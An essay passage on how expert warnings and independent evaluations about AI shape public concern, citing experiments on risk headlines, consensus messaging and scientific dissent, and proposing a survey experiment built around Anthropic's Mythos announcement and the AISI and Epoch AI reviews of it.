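In three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried people much more. This is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias. It is weaker evidence on whether warnings numb people, because reading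 a few headlines once is very different from hearing warnings for years.

Researchers have tested the effects of expert statements much more thoroughly on other subjects. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. Telling people that scientists agreed changed their view of what scientists think by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 71st percentile. It changed their own belief in the facts by only 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move them to about the 55th.

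The effect could be even smaller for AI, because experts agree on much less. A warning mild enough for all of them to accept, like the UN panel's, gives readers little reason to change their minds. Experiments of this kind also seem to be far rarer on AI than on climate change. Measuring whether people become more worried doesn't show whether they become better informed.

Public disagreement among experts also has drawbacks. In a survey experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest scientific dissent reduced public support for environmental policy (*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, 2014). An institution that reports every dispute about AI may leave some readers thinking that nobody knows anything. But hiding a real dispute would mislead readers, who would have good reason to feel deceived if they found out. It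 is probably better to explain the dispute, as Epoch AI did when it showed that people had tested different versions of Mythos.

Better information could also frighten people. If the danger is real, some of that fear is justified. And secrecy doesn't reliably prevent panic, as the rumours about the withheld cryptographic findings showed.

The Mythos case would be a good way to test whether independent reports help. One group could read Anthropic's April announcement, another the announcement with AISI's results, and a third the announcement with Epoch AI's review. Everyone would then answer the same factual questions and say how worried they were. With about 400 people in each group, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40% to 50%. Repeating the questions a month later would show how much people remembered.
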